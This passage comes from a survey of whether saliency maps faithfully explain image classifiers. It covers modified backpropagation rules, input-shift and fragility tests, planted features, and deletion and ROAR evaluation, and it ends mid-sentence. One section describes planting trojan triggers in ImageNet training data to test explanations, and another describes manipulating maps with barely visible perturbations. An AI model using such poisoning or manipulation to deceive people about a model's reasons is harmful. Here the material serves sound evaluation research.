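Each layer shrinks the difference to 40 per cent of what it was. After eight layers, the two questions have practically the same answer, although their starting vectors were at right angles. The same happens with real layers, which are much larger and differ from one another, because every column of the new product is a positive mixture of the old columns. The columns can therefore only draw closer together. Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6] turns every vector by about 53 degrees, so the vectors for "cat" and "dog" stay at right angles however many layers they pass through.

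To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a late layer with pairs of random vectors and compared the signals that reached the lower layers. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10. For most methods with modified rules, the two signals had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺ rule was within a millionth of 1. In one example on VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image were almost identical.

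DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues in 2017, did not converge. It keeps separate positive and negative scores but lets them affect each other as it passes them back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The basic LRP rule, which doesn't separate positive from negative contributions, also avoided convergence. In the usual ReLU networks, this rule is equivalent to gradient times input.

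A popular fix uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a modified rule in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that, with this fix, randomizing the weights of VGG-16 changed its maps, but mainly in the brightness of whole regions rather than the detail within them. The fix did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

The theorem concerns infinite products, and convergence is slower in convolutional layers. It does not cover guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues also accept that the fault may do little harm in some applications, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

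In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) give one explanation for both guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule. They prove that any rule of a certain type approximately reproduces the input image in a random network with one wide hidden layer. These rules remove backward signals that would pull the map away from the layer's activations. In deeper networks, each layer brings the signal closer to the activations below it, which helps the next layer do the same.

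They also tested the rank-one explanation by deleting weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them, keeping, for example, only 0.25 per cent of the input units in the linear layers. They take the resulting loss of much of the maps' content as evidence that the methods do respond to some changes in the upper layers. But the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes some matrices with zero or orthogonal columns, and deleting nearly all the weights could easily produce such matrices, so the experiment doesn't clearly refute the explanation.

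In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from only the weakest tenth of the active units in a high layer and got almost the same map as from the strongest tenth. Strong activations therefore can't be the main reason why these maps stay the same, even if, as Binder and colleagues argue, they stay influential when the weights are random. There is little disagreement that users should not rely on such a map to distinguish between two classes in the same picture.

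### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients use true slopes, so neither of these explanations applies to them. As the weight test showed, their maps keep the outline of the image because both methods multiply the slopes by the input.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, accept multiplying the slopes by the image for users who want to know each pixel's contribution to the score, but note that it is then hard to tell how much of the map comes from each. A sharp boundary between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the slopes have none. Adebayo and colleagues give the extreme case of a linear model with random weights, for which the gradient map is white noise and Integrated Gradients returns a noisy version of the image.

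When a map multiplies each pixel's value by its slope, a bright pixel with value 0.9 and slope 0.1 scores 0.09, and a dark pixel with value 0.1 and slope 0.5 scores 0.05. The bright pixel therefore looks more important, although the class score is five times as sensitive to the dark one. A pixel with value zero scores zero whatever its slope, which is why the black background of an MNIST digit stays blank.

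### One model, two codings

Under gradient times input, black pixels score zero only because someone chose 0 as the code for black. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this into a test. They add the same vector m to every input and subtract its effect from the bias b, the constant term in each unit of the first layer:

x′ = x + m and b′ = b − w · m, so w · x′ + b′ = w · x + b

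The first-layer units receive the same totals as before, so the new network gives the same prediction for every image. The other weights and all the slopes are also unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable explanation should stay the same too.

A one-layer model with three input pixels is enough to show the problem. Suppose its weights are (2, 1, −1) and its bias is 0. If black is encoded as 0 and white as 1, an image with a white, a black and a grey pixel has values (1, 0, 0.5), and the model's output is 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

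Suppose we now subtract 1 from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0, and raise the bias by the sum of the weights, from 0 to 2. The image becomes (0, −1, −0.5), and the output is 0 − 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 1.5, as before.

| | White pixel | Black pixel | Grey pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, either coding | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, black = 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input, black = −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
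| Integrated Gradients, black baseline, either coding | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

Under gradient times input, the white pixel's score drops from the highest to zero, and the grey pixel changes from evidence against the class to evidence for it. Integrated Gradients gives the same results here with an all-zero baseline, but its scores do not change if the baseline is black in whichever coding is in use.

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST in a network with three layers of 1,024 units, which was 98.3 per cent accurate under both codings. The gradient and guided backpropagation each gave the same map under both codings, because they use only the weights and the pattern of active units. So guided backpropagation passes this test, though it does badly on the weight test. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method they applied it to.

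They regard the changed scores as incorrect attributions, but the scores are defensible because zero means black in one coding and white in the other. Compared with a white pixel, the black pixel does lower the output by 1, so the scores in the third row of the table are correct for a white baseline. The danger is that users may not know what the software's baseline represents. Developers often subtract an average from their data before training, and an all-zero baseline then represents an average image, not a black one.

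A black baseline doesn't solve the problem in general. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image, adjusted the biases, and found that Integrated Gradients failed with both the zero and the black baseline. When they added a hand-drawn cat instead, the cat appeared in the explanation of a digit. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would preserve the difference between image and baseline, and therefore the map, but the user would have to know about the pattern. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data before computing the map, which would undo the shifts they tested, but warn that other transformations could still cause problems.

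### Corners in the output surface

Maps can also differ between two images that a person can't tell apart, even when the model and the coding are unchanged. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, had classified correctly. They raised or lowered each pixel's value at random by the same small amount. The predicted class did not change, but for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

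The random changes are less serious than the figure suggests. A typical 224 by 224 input has about 50,000 pixels, so the top 1,000 are a small part of the map, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that the map's overall shape did not change much. Carefully chosen changes had a larger effect. In one example, the bright area moved from a truck to the cloud above it, while the prediction remained "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

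Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that barely visible changes to an image could produce a saliency map chosen in advance, while the network's output stayed almost constant. This worked for all six methods they tried on VGG-16, including guided backpropagation and LRP.

Their explanation is geometric. The inputs that receive a particular score form a surface in the space of all inputs, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Neighbouring inputs have similar gradients where the surface is nearly flat, but where it bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction greatly without changing the score.

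ReLU networks have surfaces made of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners. A simple example is the larger of two inputs, which a single ReLU can compute:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both give an output of 1. The gradient is (1, 0) at the first input, so all the importance goes to x₁, and (0, 1) at the second, so it all goes to x₂. The points where f equals 1 form an L shape, and the two inputs lie on either side of its corner.

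To get a bound on such changes, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β gives almost the same function as the ReLU, and a small β rounds off the corner. Let n(p) be the gradient at p, rescaled to length 1. For two nearby inputs p and q on the same surface, they prove under mild conditions that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

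where λ is the greatest curvature of the surface in that area, C depends on the weights, and d(p, q) is the distance along the surface. This distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, which is another way for similar images to have very different maps. The bound applies only to the gradient, though the experiments suggest that something similar holds for methods with modified backward rules.

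The remedy is to compute the map on a copy of the network with softplus units and a β of about 1, while the original network still makes the prediction. In the example above, β = 1 gives gradients of (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025) at the two inputs, so the map hardly changes between them. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a network with one layer, this method is equivalent to SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of noisy copies and a particular kind of noise. In deeper networks, the two methods gave similar-looking maps. Both made the maps much harder, though not impossible, to manipulate. The softplus method needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

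### Is an unstable map wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues deny that their results show the methods to be broken. The gradient map correctly measures sensitivity to tiny changes at one input, both before and after the image is altered. The fragility is in the network. The function max(x₁, x₂) supports their view. At (1.00, 0.99) a tiny change in x₂ has no effect, and at (0.99, 1.00) the same is true of x₁.

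This is a good defence of the gradient as a measurement. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know why the network classified a photograph as a truck, since they are unlikely to want a reason that disappears after an invisible change to the image. They can learn more about how the function behaves in that neighbourhood from the smoothed answer, which is about half for each input.

A smoothed map explains a model slightly different from the original. Sarpong and Commey note that SmoothGrad with signed scores is the exact gradient of the model's average output over noisy inputs. If the software drops the signs before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes smoothing as making maps clearer but their local information slightly less precise.

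The amount of smoothing is also a matter of judgement. Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range because the maps then looked sharp and kept the structure of the image, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that gradient maps look more like those of LRP and guided backpropagation as β gets smaller. This doesn't prove that smoothed maps share the faults of those methods, but it is a reason not to assume that a cleaner map is more faithful.

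Smilkov and colleagues did not settle whether the speckle in gradient maps reflects something real about how the network classifies images. They showed that the slopes for a single pixel vary sharply along a short line between two images that look the same, and suspected that these variations were essentially meaningless. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as unsettled.

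Another approach changes the network instead of the map. Smilkov and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy images had cleaner gradient maps even without smoothing afterwards. Such a map is still the exact gradient of the model that makes the predictions.

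## Do saliency maps find the reason when the reason is known?

We can learn how a saliency method's maps go wrong by studying how it computes them, but not how often they mark the wrong parts of an image. Nobody can count these errors on an ordinary network, because its reasons are unknown. Researchers have therefore built networks that cannot use certain parts of an image, or trained networks on data in which they control which feature predicts the label, and checked whether the maps matched what they knew about the network.

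### A strip that cannot matter

It is easier to be sure of what a network ignores than of what it uses. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet that cannot use the bottom of an image. Its last convolutional layer produces 256 grids of 14 by 14 cells, and they fixed at zero every weight from the bottom nine rows of each grid to the next layer. The top five rows still respond to part of the middle of the image, because each cell responds to a wide area, but the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, cannot affect the prediction.

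The network still classified photographs well. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 87.0 per cent of the validation images, compared with 90.4 per cent for a copy with all its connections. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the difference is small because ImageNet photographs usually show objects in the middle of the frame.

They then made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN, they asked an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another. Whatever the network's reasons are, any brightness in the strip is a mistake. They measured it as

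μ = ‖scores in the strip‖ / ‖scores in the whole map‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The square root makes the percentages look high. A uniformly bright map would get √(54/224), or about 49 per cent, although the strip covers only 24 per cent of the image.

| Method | μ on STACK-MIX | μ on STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
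| AblationCAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Uniformly bright map | 49.1% | 49.1% |

Grad-CAM's maps are clearly better than a uniform map, but they highlight a region that has no influence on the prediction. EigenCAM's maps are slightly worse than a uniform one.

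This happens because Grad-CAM gives each grid a single weight, the average of its slopes. Suppose a grid has only two cells, one for the top of the image and one for the bottom, both with an activation of 4. The class score is the top cell times 1 plus the bottom cell times 0. The slopes are (1, 0), so Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by their average, 0.5. The resulting map is (2, 2), although the bottom cell contributed nothing to the score. In the masked network, the convolutional layers still process the strip, so its cells are active, and their weight comes from the slopes of cells higher in the image. Every method in the table except HiResCAM uses one weight per grid.

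Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the problem occurs even without training. They consider a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, and cut off the lower half of its grids. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the half the network cannot use.

### What HiResCAM repairs

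Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified the averaging as a fault. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope before it adds the grids together:

map = Σₖ (∂f / ∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ, where ⊙ multiplies cell by cell

In the two-cell example, HiResCAM gives (4, 0). If the bottom cell's weight were −0.5 instead of 0, that cell would lower the class score by 2, and HiResCAM would give (4, −2). Grad-CAM would average the two slopes to 0.25 and give (1, 1), so the bottom cell would appear as evidence for the class when it is evidence against it.

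If a network has a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional one, HiResCAM is guaranteed to show how much each location contributed to the class score. The score is then a weighted sum of all the cells plus a constant, and the slopes are the weights, so each cell of a HiResCAM map is the sum of the terms at that position across the grids. On ordinary photographs, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM's bright areas were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM's map was more plausible but less faithful, because it marked only a potted plant when HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture.

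In many newer networks, including standard ResNets, the two methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer. These networks average each grid down to one number before the final layer, so all the cells of a grid have the same slope. The strip experiment is strong evidence against Grad-CAM on networks like VGG-16, but it doesn't show that the same error occurs in a ResNet.

HiResCAM also produces a misleading map for the masked network. The map is blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, because the slopes are zero in all nine disconnected rows, but only the lowest 24 per cent has no influence on the prediction. Pixels in between can still affect it through the cells above them, yet a user would conclude that the network ignores them. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells, and a cell responds to a much wider area than the patch it covers when the software stretches the map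 over the image.

### Labels decided by coin flips

Testing whether maps mark what a network does use takes more preparation. If a researcher adds a watermark to all the pictures of one class, the network may learn the watermark, or it may keep using the objects. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ruled out the second possibility. They took photographs of two similar bird species, replaced the labels with coin flips, and altered every picture whose new label was positive. The alteration was a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue, usually in only part of the picture. Since the birds no longer predict the label, a network that does well on new pictures must be using the alteration.

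They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and about 70 of them were more than 95 per cent accurate. For those, they computed how much of each map fell in the region of the alteration:

Attr% = Σ |scoreᵢ| in the region / Σ |scoreᵢ| in the whole image

The result should be close to 100 per cent. The tests covered the gradient map, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which hides random parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. None of them came close consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent for regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, where a random map would have scored 40 per cent. The results varied a lot with the type of alteration.

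Maps were often better at marking a watermark than the place where one was missing. Zhou and colleagues count both as correct, because the absence of a watermark is as good a reason for a negative prediction as its presence is for a positive one. They suspect that the networks detect watermarks and predict "negative" by default when there is none. A map of a negative prediction may then mark parts of the bird, and a user would be unlikely to guess the real reason.

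Two further experiments also had discouraging results. As a network gets more accurate in training, it must be relying more on the alteration, so the scores should rise too, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose consistently. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, but people most need help with the ones they can't easily see.

However, a map can be more useful than its Attr% suggests. Suppose a watermark covers 2 per cent of the pixels and each of its pixels scores 20 times as much as any other. Anyone looking at the map would notice the watermark at once, but Attr% would be only 29 per cent, because the low scores elsewhere add up. This could explain some of the low figures for small watermarks. It is a weaker explanation for low figures when a blur or a change of hue covers much of the picture.

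Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12,000 beer reviews and a text network whose attention weights people often read as importance scores. These weights determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. The labels were again random, and every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97 per cent accurate, so it must have used the articles, but they received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, close to their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3 per cent over 11 training runs. One likely reason is that the network mixes information between neighbouring words before it computes the attention weights, so the word "beer" may already carry information about the "the" in front of it.

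### Painted skies and hospital tags

Saliency maps did better in an earlier test with large, obvious backgrounds. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted birds onto pictures of the sky and dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest. The network they trained could tell sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures without an animal. They compared the maps from 15 methods with a mask of the background, and reported structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.78 and 0.98.

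These figures make the methods look better than they are, because the mask in this comparison was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background. The score therefore partly measures a method's consistency with itself. With a plain mask, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. VarGrad, which records how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, scored highest with the weighted mask, at 0.98, but only 0.075 with the plain one. Still, the pictures show that most of the methods gave weight to the background.

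Zhou and colleagues object that the plain mask may be wrong too. They trained a network on the same data, and it could classify either the animal or the background alone. A map that marks both the bird and the sky could then be right. The accuracy on empty backgrounds proves only that the network can use the sky, and the coin flips remove the uncertainty about whether it also uses the bird.

In another part of the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues mislabelled 10 per cent of the training pictures. The maps for these pictures were very similar to those from a network trained with the correct labels, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99. Maps are therefore a poor way to find labelling mistakes. That doesn't make them unfaithful, since a network may well use the same features, such as a bird's wing and beak, whether its answer is right or wrong.

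The same group later planted smaller features, mostly in medical images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), they added a hospital's tag to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other pictures moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class. They counted a network as normal if no planted feature moved more than 10 per cent. This test is better evidence than accuracy alone, because it measures the tag's effect on the predictions directly.

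They then gave both networks pictures with a tag and compared the maps with a mask that marked only the tag. A faithful method's maps should match the mask for the network that relies on the tag but not for the normal one. Each cell in the table gives the SSIM for the network that relies on the tag, followed by the SSIM for the normal network.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
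| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first numbers are high, and highest for guided backpropagation, but the second numbers are nearly as high. For the dogs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. Areas that are blank in both pictures raise the SSIM score, so the gap between the two numbers is more informative than their level, and most of the gaps are small. An engineer who saw a bright tag on one of these maps could not safely conclude that the network was using it.

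A blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the four methods revealed it reliably. Detection is hardest when an engineer doesn't suspect the tag and has only pictures without it. No map can mark a tag that isn't there, so the only possible warning is that the maps of ordinary pictures look odd. For three of the methods, these maps did differ between the two networks, with an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42, but an engineer with only one network can't make that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different measure for the same situation and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious features.

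Both studies also asked people to judge the networks. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating fell from 4 for a normal network to 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it stayed at 3. Most participants noticed that the faulty network's maps highlighted something unexpected, but they rejected networks more firmly when the predicted labels were wrong.

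In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people and warned half of the groups about possible spurious features. The median rating of the faulty network was 4 without any explanation. SmoothGrad maps made people slightly more cautious, lowering the median to 3 whether or not they had been warned. Only one group clearly opposed selling the network, with a median of 2. That group had been warned and saw results from TCAV instead of a map. TCAV tests whether a concept chosen by the user, such as a tag, affects the network's prediction of a class.

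### Planted triggers

Security researchers plant trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used trojans to test explanations. They put a small picture in about one of every 3,000 ImageNet training images and changed those images' labels. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture then made a ResNet-50 answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time, and a green star made it label 98.0 per cent of wallet pictures as orangutans.

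They tested 16 methods from a standard software library on 100 images with such a patch, using both the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured the correlation between each map and the patch's location. Only occlusion, one of the oldest methods, consistently beat an edge detector used for comparison. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. The gradient map, LIME and three other methods that remove or replace features beat the edge detector slightly on average. The rest, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, did not beat it.

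Most of these methods did badly even though the trigger was in plain view and controlled the prediction. The measure is again strict. If the network recognises the emoji by its eyes, a map that marks only the eyes is faithful, but its correlation with the whole patch is low. Occlusion has an advantage here because it covers compact areas, and the trigger is compact. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to do badly with very small features, very large ones, and several that work together.

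### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known success of saliency maps concerns a spurious feature that nobody planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a long-used benchmark of photographs. The two recognised horses about equally well, but for one of them, LRP maps of some horse pictures were brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one.

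Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the idea by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that a map can expose a fault like this from a single test image. Benchmark accuracy could not have exposed it, because the test pictures had the same tags.

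This is good evidence that a map can lead people to a real fault, but the classifier was not a neural network. It used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's local features with a fixed formula. The other classifier was a neural network. Removing the tag had almost no effect on it, and its maps correctly highlighted the horse and rider. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs does give the tag high relevance, but this finding rests on the maps themselves, which are weaker evidence than a test on edited pictures.

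A less famous result from the 2019 study is more relevant to neural networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps for each class by similarity to see whether the network recognised that class in more than one way. One group of aeroplane maps was bright at the borders of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the others by repeating their edge pixels, which usually gave aeroplane pictures plain blue bands. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they looked through maps of all 20 classes by hand.

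In both cases, researchers used the map to find a possible reason and confirmed it with an experiment. Defenders of saliency maps can fairly say that people should use them this way, and that a method is worth having if it sometimes finds a fault nobody suspected. The study doesn't report how many suspicious bright spots turned out not to affect the prediction, so we can't tell from it how often a map is right. The hospital tags suggest that false alarms could be common, but a false alarm does little harm if someone checks it by editing a few pictures.

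### Is an artificial model a fair test?

Networks that have the bottom of their grids cut off or are trained on coin flips are built only for testing, so a method could fail on them and still work on ordinary networks. Casper and colleagues describe trojans as one way to gain evidence about a method, not as a sufficient measure of its value.

These tests are in some ways easier than real use. Networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, most of the planted features are visible, and the researchers chose pictures that contained them. A real spurious feature may be faint or mixed up with legitimate ones. If a saliency method misses a planted watermark, that is therefore a reason to doubt it elsewhere, but finding the watermark is only weak evidence that it would work in harder cases.

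Researchers may also be wrong about the correct map, which is a more serious difficulty. They know that the network uses the emoji, but not which part of it. They know that it can use the sky, but perhaps not whether it also uses the bird. The strip experiment avoids this problem because it depends only on what the network cannot use. Its result is therefore the hardest to dispute, although it covers only one family of methods and one type of network. All the image networks in these tests are convolutional, so the figures are weak evidence about vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

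Results may not carry over from one set of pictures to another. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect two small artificial lesions, either on smooth random noise or on brain scans. The methods ranked differently on the two backgrounds, although the lesions were identical. One version of LRP did well on the scans and less well on the noise, and PatternNet did the opposite. Guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background. The gradient map did relatively well on both, but it also marked lesions in some pictures that had none, mostly brain scans.

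Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone relies on a map, in which developers train a network that must use a certain feature and check that their chosen method marks it. The lesion experiment suggests that developers should do this with the kind of images they work with. The hospital tag results suggest that they should also test the method on a network that ignores the feature.

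## Can faithfulness be measured when the model's reasons are unknown?

Researchers don't know the reasons behind an ordinary network's predictions, so they have tried other ways to check a saliency map. Some compare the map with the parts of the same picture that people marked, and others remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and see how the prediction changes.

### Overlap with what people mark

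Many image datasets include boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects. In the pointing game, a saliency map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the box. Another common measure is how much of the region formed by the map's highest-scoring pixels overlaps with the area people outlined.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) illustrates the flaw with a photograph of a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road, a faithful map will mark the road and lose points for it. A faithful map for the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag would count as a miss. A method that always outlined the object would get a perfect score whatever the network did. Sarpong and Commey therefore object that using these measures confuses plausibility with faithfulness.

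Researchers still report how well saliency maps overlap with human annotations. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) found that their method's pointing-game accuracy on brain scans was 71 per cent higher than HiResCAM's, meaning that its maps pointed to tumours more often. This is evidence of faithfulness only if the network relies on the tumours themselves. The researchers recognise this problem and also report deletion and insertion scores, which need no human annotations. Overlap is a fairer test when researchers know that the network uses the marked region, as with a planted trigger.

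### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both scores. For deletion, the software sorts the pixels by their scores on the map, replaces them with a blank value in that order, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. For insertion, it starts from a blank picture and restores the pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the areas under the two curves as averages over N steps:

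deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(picture with its top k pixels blanked)

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ f(blank picture with the top k pixels restored)

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, so two maps with very different brightness can score the same.

Suppose a network gives a picture a 0.9 probability of showing a goldfish, and a blank picture 0.1. The first picture has four patches. Map A ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, and map B ranks them in reverse.

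| Step | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Map A does better on both scores. Real comparisons are often less clear, because sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, as *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out.

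The result also depends on what fills the blank pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval patch is restored on a plain grey background, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the picture. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred patch contained, and the aim is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible".

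### Missing evidence or a damaged picture?

Covering part of a picture can lower a classifier's probability without removing the evidence it used. The probability may fall because the goldfish is gone, or because the network wasn't trained on pictures with grey holes in them. If a grey square anywhere in the picture reduced the probability to 0.1, maps A and B would get the same excellent deletion score of 0.1.

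Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way was 63.5 per cent accurate. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and most of the original fall probably happened because the altered photographs were unlike those the first network was trained on.

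In the ROAR ("remove and retrain") test, Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels of every training and test picture with a saliency method, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training pictures. If the method found the informative pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained on pictures with the same share of random pixels replaced. They trained five networks for each setting, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs.

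The gradient map, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings on any of the three datasets, and usually did worse. All three had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad failed too, but two similar methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores for each noisy copy of the image before averaging them.

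The signs of the scores may explain part of the bad result. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, all three did better than random, but only slightly. Squaring moves large negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so the original rankings had probably put many influential pixels last.

### The retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different network from the one the map explains. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. If it does not fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information.

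The second possibility can make a faithful map look unfaithful. Suppose every horse picture has the same tag in both lower corners, and the original network reads only the left one. A faithful map marks the left tag, but when that tag is removed, the new network learns to use the right one and stays just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing at several levels of removal should reveal a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone. But in this example, the drop would come only when the map's ranking happened to reach the right tag, which the original network ignored.

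The position or shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map leads to the removal of the object, but this leaves a grey hole in the same place, which the new network can learn to use instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad result. They found the same problem with real pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the shapes of the removed areas, without any pixel values, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy for one saliency method, compared with 85 per cent for networks trained on whole pictures.

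Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to recognise. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise:

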